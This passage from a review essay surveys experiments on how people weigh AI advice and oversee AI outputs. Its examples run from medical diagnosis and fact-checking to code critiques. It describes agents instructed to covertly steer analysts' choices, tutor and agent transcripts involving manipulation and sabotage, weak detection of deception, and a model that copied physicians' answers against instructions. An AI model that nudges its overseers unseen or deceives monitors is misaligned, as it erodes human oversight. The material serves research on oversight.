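People did better with either kind of advice than with none, but the overall difference between the two kinds was not significant. Those who answered first reached 93.2% accuracy, marginally above the AI's own, and so achieved complementarity.

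They were fairly good at telling right advice from wrong. When the AI rightly contradicted them, they switched about 59% of the time, and when it wrongly contradicted them, they kept their answer 84% of the time. But they looked again only when the AI disagreed with them, and on pairs that the AI got wrong, their first answer was also wrong about a quarter of the time. An overseer who reviews only disagreements will miss every case where both make the same mistake.

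Letting people decide when to see the advice did not help either. In the first of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, participants asked for it on 27% of the pairs and then followed it more readily than when it appeared automatically. But they did worse on the pairs where they didn't ask and the AI would have been right, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly.

The studies differ in too many ways to show why first judgments seemed more useful for faces than for heart sounds. One difference is that the people comparing faces knew the AI could be wrong but never saw an accuracy figure. The physicians were given a figure of 96%, which was a good reason to defer to the AI at first but not later.

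When the adviser is a chatbot, the order of advice can also affect the AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 US physicians work through written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with the physician's. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when they gave their own assessment before consulting the AI, and 85% when the AI went first. The AI alone scored 87%. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for treatment, physicians scored significantly higher when the AI went first, by 8.9 points.

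A likely contributor is that the physician's diagnoses influenced the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% of the time when it had not. This happened even though the AI had been instructed to disregard the physician's answers. An interface could avoid this by recording the physician's answer and keeping it from the AI until both have finished. In *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (2026), Azra Bihorac, a physician who teaches medical AI, proposes a similar demonstration for hospitals choosing a diagnostic tool.

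### How far expertise protects

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on screen. The AI was a real model that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. On average, its advice made the experts' estimates more accurate.

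Rosbach and colleagues also report an "automation bias rate" of 7%. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one common genetic test needs at least that share of tumour cells. In 38 cases, an expert was right alone but wrong with incorrect AI advice. The 7% is those 38 cases as a share of all 560 estimates made with AI help, including those where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. The share must be higher among estimates that experts got right alone, and higher still among those where the AI was wrong. Another 29 estimates changed from wrong to right, so by this yes-or-no standard the advice did slightly more harm than good, even though it reduced the average error.

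The two-week gap makes these counts harder to interpret. An expert whose first estimate was 27% might have said 23% the second time even without advice, and no group repeated the task alone to show how often this happens. The study probably also overstates how much weight experts gave the AI. Its regression gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as the expert's own first estimate, well above the 0.3 typical with human advisers. But a second estimate made without advice would also tend to resemble the AI's, because both track the true percentage.

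In the study, experts relied less on the AI if they were more experienced or more confident when working alone. Time pressure increased reliance. It also made the errors from overturned judgments larger, though it did not make overturned judgments more common.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience also helped radiologists when the AI was wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms after seeing an AI's suggested category. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all experience levels were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

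Some kinds of help may even harm skilled professionals. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammography readers in which a computer aid made the six most skilled readers less likely to detect difficult cancers. This fits the theory, in which a skilled overseer has less to gain and more to lose from an adviser of unknown quality. But six readers is a very small sample, and researchers who single out the best performers should expect some to do worse next time by chance.

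### Planted errors and the missing comparison

Training in the use of AI might also protect against wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an AI's answers. Each physician diagnosed up to six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

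In one case Bihorac recounts, a woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, weakness that worsened through the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis. The planted suggestion was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a different disease, and it cited an electrical muscle test missing from the case notes. An attentive reader could have caught the error from the notes alone.

Physicians given sound AI suggestions on all six cases scored 84.9% on a test of diagnostic reasoning, and those given wrong suggestions on three of the cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. That gap is an average over all six cases, so if the sound suggestions on the other three worked equally well in both groups, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, a journal's summary service,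 so the effect on those who read a wrong suggestion was probably larger.

These results do not show that physicians would have done better without the AI, because every physician in the trial had AI advice. The gap combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the lost benefit of right ones. If the same physicians would have scored 75% alone, advice that was wrong half the time would have lowered their score by less than 2 points. Dratsch and colleagues' comparison of right with wrong suggestions also lacks a measure of performance without AI. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, since every physician had taken it.

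A larger study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) did measure clinicians' accuracy without AI. Bihorac reports that 457 US clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure, and that their accuracy fell 11.3 points below this baseline when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. Showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used recovered little of the loss. Apparently, this information did not tell clinicians whether the model's conclusion was right.

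### Too little weight and double counting

Trials with planted errors are designed to find over-reliance, but professionals also neglect good advice. Sánchez cites a trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with access to it scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not significant.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) examined how radiologists can make both kinds of mistake at once. The researchers varied whether radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information about the patient. The contextual information improved diagnoses, but the predictions did not consistently do so. The researchers then compared the radiologists' stated probabilities with those of an ideal Bayesian, who revises each probability by exactly as much as the evidence warrants.

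Radiologists departed from this ideal in two ways. They gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, and they treated its prediction as independent of what they had already seen, although both drew partly on the same image. The second mistake is the correlation neglect in Amin and colleagues' model, and it leads people to give advice too much weight.

An invented example shows how the two mistakes interact. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50% chance of an abnormality, and the AI's prediction, taken alone, would multiply the odds by four. The probability should rise to 80% if the prediction rests entirely on evidence the radiologist has missed, but stay at 50% if it rests only on evidence the radiologist has already considered. If the radiologist treats the prediction as new evidence in both cases but gives it half its proper weight, measured in log odds, the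 odds double and the probability becomes 67%. That is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

General advice to trust the AI more, or less, would improve one of these cases and worsen the other. The radiologist needs to know how much the AI's prediction adds to their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to route each case either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

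### Advice on questions without a right answer

Heart sounds and X-rays have correct answers, but an overseer may also have to decide which outcome to measure or which method to use. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a trial that tested the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. The trial used one of Anthropic's own Claude models.

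Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, gave 50 professional data analysts a task with an agent called Claude Code, which writes and runs computer code. A fictional farming cooperative offered its members a subsidised advisory service. From data on the farms, each analyst had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and then recommend whether to extend it to everyone or discontinue it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3–4%, but had not said how to measure productivity. Analysts had to make four decisions along the way, with two defensible options for each, as Turner (2026) sets out in *AI advice and expert judgment*:

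| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison | Changes over time in enrolled farms against changes in others | Levels of productivity, with statistical adjustment |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to production |

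For each decision and for the final recommendation, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its view if the data clearly pointed the other way. Because the favoured option was chosen at random, any tendency of analysts to side with their agent had to result from the agent's influence.

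On the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Put another way, the agent's support made an option about 72 percentage points more likely to be the analyst's choice. Herdagdelen and colleagues tested three other effects as well:

| Effect of the agent's assigned lean | Size (percentage points) | p-value |
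|---|---|---|
| Choosing the favoured analytical option | +72 | below 0.001 |
| Making the favoured final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| Making a recommendation at odds with one's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| Switching from a position already taken | +53 | below 0.001 |

The direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller and not statistically significant, but the agent could still influence the recommendation indirectly, through the analysts' choices. *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that each analytical choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to carry it across the board's threshold. Influencing how an analyst measured the gain made it less necessary to argue about what to do with the result. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned leans on the four analytical decisions correctly predicted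 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), on the German site KIberblick, reports that analysts who had already taken a side switched to the other 60% of the time when the agent opposed them. Combined with the 53-point effect on switching, this implies that they switched only about 7% of the time when the agent agreed with them. These percentages are probably based on few decisions, however. The agent stated its side first on 77% of the 200 decisions, which leaves at most 46 on which the analyst spoke first, and the agent would have opposed the analyst on only about half of those.

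### Persuasion, convenience or indifference

Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along to save effort. Persuaded analysts would need to hear the case for the other option, while those saving effort would need a reason or a requirement to think about the choice.

Analysts' written explanations suggest that the agent persuaded them. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. The switching result also suggests persuasion, since the analysts who switched had a view and gave it up. But people can borrow an argument to defend a choice they made for another reason, and an analyst who had just accepted the agent's plan had its arguments readily available.

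Convenience better explains other results. According to KIberblick, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives on 39% of the decisions. The agent was already writing the code, so accepting its option required almost no work. The analysts were also advising a fictional cooperative, so they had less reason to deliberate than they would have with a real client.

Relying on the agent may also have been sensible. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports results for eleven further analysts who did the task without AI. Serious errors in method or code affected 55% of their analyses, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 with the agent. They had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill, and 55% of eleven is only six people. Still, an analyst who watches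 an agent write sound code has some reason to trust its suggestions, although skill at coding doesn't settle which outcome the cooperative should care about.

The explanation hardest to dismiss is that the professionals were indifferent between the options and so lost nothing by following the agent's recommendation. Both options were defensible, so there was no correct answer for the agent to lead them away from. Over-reliance, as defined for yes-or-no advice, therefore can't occur here, and nobody can say that a weight of 0.86 was too high.

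But in this trial, the choice of measure changed the conclusion. An analyst could reasonably be indifferent between two measures of productivity, but the board would not be if one favoured extending the programme and the other favoured ending it. An analyst who saw this could have run the analysis both ways and told the board that the answer depended on the measure. Indifference also doesn't explain well why some analysts abandoned a position they had already taken, unless they held it very loosely.

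A further trial could distinguish between these explanations by varying what the agent provides. If analysts followed the agent's preference as often without arguments as with them, persuasion could not be the main cause. If they followed it much less often when the code for both options was ready to run, convenience would be a major cause.

### What the analysts reported

Only 15% of the analysts mentioned the agent in their explanations, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who followed the agent on every decision were as confident as the others. None of them guessed that the agent's position had been assigned.

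These figures do not prove that the analysts were unaware of the influence, though some accounts of the trial treat them as proof. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. The researchers asked them to justify their choices, and people usually answer such a question by giving reasons, not by saying where they first heard them. The analysts had also made the final decisions themselves, so calling those decisions their own was not clearly a mistake.

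The written explanations did not reveal how far the AI agent had shaped the analysis. For anyone who relies on an expert's signature, it makes little difference whether the expert was unaware of the influence or just didn't mention it. Other professionals have gone further and denied being influenced. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents saw listings with altered prices and anchored on them as heavily as students did. The students admitted the price had affected them, while the estate agents largely insisted they had relied on the property and their professional judgment.

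A reviewer looking for errors would not detect the influence either, because each option was sound. The reviewer would have to ask which alternatives the analyst considered and how the result changed under each. Herdagdelen and colleagues also suggest changing the agent so that it gives the best argument for every option or asks for the analyst's view before offering its own. In the trial, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Asking first may not be enough, since analysts who had already taken a position often gave it up, as some physicians did in the heart-sound experiment.

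### From random to systematic leans

The trial was a strong test of influence in one setting, a single task with artificial data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The agent had explicit instructions to argue for one side, so an agent without such instructions might favor one side less forcefully and influence each decision less.

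When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so an ordinary agent would push most analysts in the same direction. In the trial, coin tosses pushed different analysts in different directions, and a reader comparing their reports could have seen from the disagreements that the answer was uncertain. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of a false consensus among teams that use the same model, including teams that review the safety of AI systems.

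## Experiments on people checking AI outputs with AI help

The most direct evidence on oversight comes from experiments in which people judge one AI's output with help from another AI. Most of these judgments have a right answer, unlike the analysts' choices of method, so researchers can measure whether people gave the assisting AI too much or too little weight.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

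Jain and colleagues tested their fact-checking assistant on 1,918 sentences from real replies by Google's chatbot Gemini. Three trained raters had judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct. The AI matched that verdict on 87.7% of the sentences. Members of the public working without AI help matched it 75.1% of the time on average. Between five and six of them rated each sentence, and their majority vote matched the trained raters' verdict on 80.6% of the sentences (the paper's appendix gives 84.7%).

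On these figures, the AI should have the last word. If its errors and a single rater's errors were unrelated, the AI would be right in about 70% of their disagreements. But its accuracy varied a great deal with its confidence (the agreement between its repeated runs):

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI accuracy | Accuracy of people's majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 1,638 | About 92% | About 82% |
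| 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All sentences | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

(The top row follows from the other two.) People also found the low-confidence sentences harder, but their accuracy fell by only about 11 points, while the AI's fell by about 32. Jain and colleagues therefore used a routing rule that accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the people's majority vote otherwise. This rule classified 89.3% of the sentences correctly, about 30 more sentences than the AI alone. The gain was statistically significant, so the team achieved complementarity without anyone weighing advice.

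The AI's overall accuracy of 87.7% is a misleading guide to the weight it deserves on the 280 routed sentences. Figures from a later group of raters imply that when an unassisted person disagreed with the AI on one of these sentences, the person was right about 58% of the time. A rater who knew only the AI's overall accuracy would sensibly defer to it in these cases.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they report the result, and they did not test the rule on new ones, so the reported gain is probably slightly too large. The rule also beat the AI alone at other thresholds below 74%, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

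### What to show the raters

On the routed sentences, an assistant is less accurate than the people it is supposed to help, so it has the least to offer there. To test whether it could still help, Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. The forms of assistance showed different parts of the AI's output: its search results, the quotations it had selected as evidence, its reasoning on each claim, its verdicts and its confidence. The researchers warned every assisted group that this information could be misleading.

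The table shows the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences, for some of these groups:

| What raters saw | All sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The above, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
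| The above, plus confidence | No significant change | 84% | Significantly lower |
| Two opposed outputs | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did about 15 points better than unassisted raters when the AI was right and about 16 points worse when it was wrong. The AI was right on only three in five of these sentences, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. (The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.)

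Showing raters evidence without a verdict improved their accuracy when the AI was right and didn't reduce it when the AI was wrong, probably because raters may draw the right conclusion from a quotation that the AI misread. Their errors were also more independent of the AI's than when they saw verdicts and reasoning. Unassisted raters were 10 points more accurate when the AI was right than when it was wrong, presumably because some sentences were hard for both. The gap was 15 points with evidence and about 41 with verdicts and reasoning.

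The case for evidence is weaker than this contrast suggests. The overall gain from evidence had a p-value of 0.023, which would not be significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons. Evidence did significantly better than only two of the other eight forms of help, the opposed outputs and the verdict with confidence. A bare verdict, with no reasoning or confidence, also helped when it was right and did no significant harm when it was wrong.

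The opposed outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't, avoided over-reliance but didn't help raters. Raters had twice as much text to read as with the next longest form, so many may have ignored it. Longer exchanges may work better. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debates with three turns per side raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%.

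Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus did not significantly change overall accuracy, and raters who saw the AI's verdicts and reasoning still did worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong. Every form of help, including evidence, made raters slower.

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence and took a majority vote. On the routed sentences, these raters were right 75.1% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. Using this vote for the routed sentences raised the team's accuracy on the full set to 91.3%, significantly above the 89.3% with unassisted people. Much of that gain came from pooling, since the team would have scored about 89.8% with one evidence-assisted rater per routed sentence.

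### Practised raters

Practice may also have contributed to the 91.3%, because the new ratings came from a pool that included people from the earlier experiments. A third wave of experiments makes this more likely, because unassisted raters averaged 74.1% on the routed sentences, up from 67.3%. That was within a point of the average for the evidence-assisted raters whose ratings went into the 91.3%.

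Showing these raters evidence no longer improved their accuracy significantly, and showing them the full output, with verdicts and confidence, reduced it from 74.1% to 70.0%. Less practised raters had been about as accurate with similar help, so seeing the AI's verdict seems to have cancelled most of the benefit of practice.

The AI was still right on 60.5% of the routed sentences, but the unassisted raters' lead over it had grown from 7 points to 14. Its verdict therefore deserved less weight than before, and raters apparently did not reduce the weight enough. Raters may have improved for reasons other than practice, for instance because less able people had stopped taking part. Either way, help that works for new raters needs testing again once raters are better at the task.

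### Nine kinds of task

Rishub Jain also directed a project that tested whether routing works beyond fact-checking. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,886 questions from nine datasets, covering web research, long documents, logic puzzles, expert knowledge and deception by AI assistants. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and 420 members of the public gave three to five answers per question.

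The researchers left one dataset out of the routing tests because the AI got 98.3% of it right. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set the routing thresholds and tested the rules on the other 952. The AI got 68.9% of these right, and the people's majority vote got 49.9% right.

The best routing rules scored 69.3%, 0.4 points higher than the AI alone. That is four more right answers out of 952, three in a web research dataset and one among graduate-level science questions. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, so they can't distinguish it from no gain.

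People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions. A router that sent exactly these questions to people would have scored about 78%, so the actual rules achieved less than a twentieth of the possible gain. The AI's confidence could not be used to identify these questions, for reasons that differed between tasks.

On the three deception datasets, the AI's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Xu and colleagues measured confidence sensitivity, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is chance. They tried 39 ways of calculating the AI's confidence, but even the best got only about 52%, and recalibration can't fix this.

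Across all tasks, the best confidence measures reached about 80%, making them a fairly good guide to when the AI is wrong. But routing questions well also requires predicting whether a person would do better. On 122 test questions where the AI had low confidence, it scored 37.7% and unassisted individuals scored 28.4%, so low confidence mostly identified questions that were hard for everyone.

In the deception datasets, which matter most for oversight, people read a transcript and judged whether the AI assistant's behaviour was suspicious. In Hidden Agenda, a tutor might secretly try to get a user to click a dubious link. In Web of Lies, the assistant might argue for false answers, and in SHADE-Arena, an agent might carry out sabotage alongside its assigned work. The majority vote of the human judges was slightly more accurate than the AI's judgement on Hidden Agenda (83.3% against 81.7%),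 but less accurate on Web of Lies (73.3% against 81.7%) and SHADE-Arena (42.2% against 57.8%).

The SHADE-Arena scores are low enough to raise doubts about the labels. About two-thirds of the transcripts were labelled deceptive, so answering "suspicious" every time would have scored higher than both the people and the AI. The researchers also labelled a transcript non-deceptive if the agent had not completed its sabotage, so an overseer who noticed a failed attempt could be marked wrong.

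Xu and colleagues found patterns that a better router might use. In Hidden Agenda, people caught social manipulation that the AI missed, such as steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, but missed technical threats that the AI caught, such as disguised links. Routing by type of threat might therefore work better than routing by confidence. But the researchers found this pattern by looking through the answers afterwards in a small dataset, and did not test it on new transcripts.

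### Two candidate answers, or many small questions

Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on the low-confidence questions. One showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on questions the AI had answered correctly and from 19.3% to 24.6% on those it had got wrong, though the second increase was not significant.

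Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, partly because people adopted an AI suggestion 61% of the time when the AI's own answer was wrong. But people without help got four in five of those questions wrong, and people with help did no worse, so many who adopted a wrong suggestion probably replaced one wrong answer with another.

Evidence had much the same effect in the earlier fact-checking study, with a clear gain when the AI was right and a small, non-significant one when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues called that result ideal, judging the help by whether it did harm when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues applied a stricter standard, whether the help enabled people to correct the AI, and neither kind of help clearly met it.

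The other kind of help split each question into an average of about nine smaller ones. GPT-5-mini answered all of these, and people were asked for input on the roughly one in five where its confidence was below 80%. The model then merged the answers into a final one. A person's judgment therefore counted mainly where the AI was unsure.

This worked best when the parts were independent of each other. On 20 web research questions, accuracy rose from 45% for unassisted people to 55%, while the AI alone scored 30%. On questions about long stories, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but the AI alone scored the same, and it had handled almost every part. On graduate-level science questions, which often require considering several constraints together, accuracy fell from 50% to 8% (one right answer in 12).

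Splitting the task was useless for detecting deception. In the detailed results of Xu and colleagues' paper, the final answer was wrong on all 17 transcripts, while the majority vote of unassisted people was right on nine. The paper's introduction instead reports a change of zero points on these datasets. In one case, a tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link, and the AI split the conversation into ten questions about gardening. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Guessing should get some yes-or-no questions right, so the merged answers probably didn't address the original question at all.

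### Why the two studies differ

Routing worked in the fact-checking study because people did better than the AI where the AI was unsure. On the low-confidence questions in Xu and colleagues' study, people's majority vote beat the AI in four of the eight datasets but was slightly less accurate overall (35.2% against 37.7%), partly because the AI's overall lead over people was larger in that study (19 points) than in the fact-checking study (7 points).

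The form of the task probably matters too. When the task is to judge whether a sentence is accurate, an AI that guesses is right about half the time, and a person with a search engine has a good chance of doing better. Many of Xu and colleagues' questions had more than two options or were open-ended, and some required expert knowledge. On these questions, the person and the AI could easily both be wrong, even if they made different mistakes.

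Xu and colleagues' data offer some support for this explanation. Their web research dataset was the closest to fact-checking. On its 20 low-confidence test questions, the people's majority vote was right on nine and the AI was right on six. People also led in three other datasets, but by only one or two questions. Three of the four answers gained by routing came from the web research dataset.

The two studies also measured the AI's confidence differently. Jain and colleagues trained their AI for one task and measured how often its runs agreed. Xu and colleagues mainly used a general model's own statements of confidence, adjusted for past accuracy. Agreement between runs was no better than stated confidence on the deception datasets, so switching measures would not have solved the problem there.

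Both studies used members of the public, so neither shows what experts would add. Xu and colleagues allowed participants to consult other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. Some supposedly unassisted answers may therefore contain AI errors, which would make people's mistakes more like GPT-5-mini's and reduce the potential gain from routing.

The studies may also differ less than their headline results suggest. Based on the effect in the fact-checking study, Xu and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,500 questions to detect a similar benefit from routing, but after setting some aside for calibration, they tested on only 952. Unlike Jain and colleagues, they chose their thresholds on separate data, which removes one source of upward bias in the results.

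Neither AI is nearly as capable as the best models of late 2026. A stronger AI would leave fewer errors for people to correct, but routing could still help if those errors occurred in cases where the AI was unsure but people were confident.

### AI critiques of code

An adviser can also point out possible errors and leave the rating to the person. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to comment on code written by ChatGPT. To create errors with known locations, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one. They then trained CriticGPT on contractors' rankings of different critiques.

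OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) compared human reviewers with CriticGPT, a model that comments on bugs in code. CriticGPT caught many more of the deliberately inserted bugs than the reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Other reviewers started with CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them, or add their own. The paper reports that people with this help outperformed people without it 60% of the time.

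Reviewers assisted by CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than unassisted reviewers, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. Their critiques included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. They often deleted its comments and less often added new ones, so they mainly filtered what it had found. On completeness alone, this is augmentation without complementarity. But McAleese and colleagues found that the human-AI team was better at catching real problems while limiting spurious ones than any version of the AI alone.

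A list of comments has an advantage over a single verdict because a reviewer can accept some comments and reject others. But reviewers may stop looking for problems that aren't on the list, and then they will miss any bug the AI missed.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters disagreed that strongly with a "flawless" rating only 6% of the time. The critic had evidently found errors that people overlook, but some of the difference could come from second raters being persuaded by its arguments. These answers had no inserted bugs against which to check the raters' verdicts.

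### Later work on critiques

CriticGPT's successor reviews code in OpenAI's Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, gave the reviewer access to the whole code base and the ability to run code. They also made it more selective, accepting that it would miss some bugs, because developers tend to ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. The aim is to show the comments for which this quantity is highest:

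P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

As an invented example, suppose that catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5. The comment is worth showing if it has more than a 23% chance of being right. If catching the bug would save only 12 minutes, the threshold rises to 88%. By applying this threshold, the designers in effect discount weak advice before a person sees it.

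Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, although a change doesn't prove that the comment was right. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. That would be a mistake with any reviewer, but especially with one designed to leave out doubtful findings. For some agent actions that used to need a user's approval, OpenAI has since introduced a separate AI agent that approves or denies them instead, which gives the AI's judgment full weight (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

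AI comments don't always help people find serious errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI reviews changed what expert developers paid attention to. The developers found more minor issues but no more serious ones, saved no time and were no more confident. The tool's design may matter. *ExCritique* (2026) reports that people checking AI-written explanations found more problematic examples with an interactive tool than with a simpler one.

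AI systems can also critique each other's critiques. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with people answering difficult maths and English questions. The stages below use the larger of their two AI models on the maths questions:

| What people saw | People's accuracy | Accuracy of the latest AI stage shown |
|---|---|---|
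| The question only | 43.8% | – |
| Two AI answers | 68.8% | 63.3% |
| Also two AI critiques of the answers | 70.3% | 61.7% |
| Also two AI critiques of the critiques | 65.6% | 64.1% |

People did better than the AI at every stage, though the comparison favours them somewhat because they saw two AI outputs at each stage, while the AI figure is the average for a single output. Most of the improvement came from seeing two worked answers. The first critiques added only 1.5 points, about one question on a test of this size, and the next layer brought no further gain. On the English questions with the smaller model, the first critiques raised accuracy more, from 59.4% to 67.2%, but accuracy again fell slightly with the next layer.

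Overseers who read the same critique may give more similar ratings without becoming more accurate, which leads to the double counting described earlier. In a very small example from *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper using one shared AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower range could be due to chance, but anyone who saw only the new scores might think reviewers disagreed less about the paper than they did.

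### How the weighting policies fared

Neither Jain and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues told people how much weight to give the AI. They set it indirectly, by choosing which cases people decided and what they saw first. The table gives accuracy on each study's full test set, using majority votes for the people:

| Policy | Fact-checking, earlier raters | Fact-checking, practised raters | Xu and colleagues' tasks |
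|---|---|---|---|
| People decide every case alone | 80.6% | 85.8% | 49.9% |
| AI decides every case | 87.7% | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| Routing, people work alone | 89.3% | 90.3% | 69.3% |
| Routing, people see evidence | 91.3% | 90.5% | – |
| Routing, people see verdicts, reasoning and confidence | – | 88.9% | – |
| Routing, people see two candidate answers | – | – | 69.3% |
| Routing, people answer parts of the question | – | – | 69.2% |

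Every version of routing scored at least slightly higher than the AI alone. Jain and colleagues also had people judge every sentence with AI help. These raters did better than unassisted people but did not outperform the AI, because they got too many cases wrong where the AI was confident and right.

The routing made more difference than what people saw on the routed cases. Showing evidence added 2 points with the earlier raters, though part of that gain probably came from practice, and it added almost nothing with the practised raters. Showing the practised raters the AI's verdicts, reasoning and confidence lowered their team's score by 1.4 points.

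Routing a sentence to people who never see the AI's verdict gives that verdict no weight. Ideally, raters would follow the AI selectively, because on the routed fact-checking sentences it was still right in roughly 40% of its disagreements with earlier unassisted raters, and someone who could recognise those cases would gain by following it. However, practised raters who saw the verdict were less accurate than those who never saw it.

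## Records of advice use in deployed systems

The raters in these studies knew that researchers would score their answers. Records from deployed systems show how people use advice in their ordinary jobs, where a wrong decision can leave a child in danger or keep a harmless defendant in jail. But these records have weaknesses that experiments can avoid. The advice usually isn't randomly assigned, so cases with advice may differ from cases without it. The records often cover only a selected subset of cases, and the right answer may never be known.

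### Wrong risk scores in child-welfare screening

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, using records such as a family's past contact with welfare services and the courts. If the tool predicts a high enough risk that a child will have to leave home, it labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

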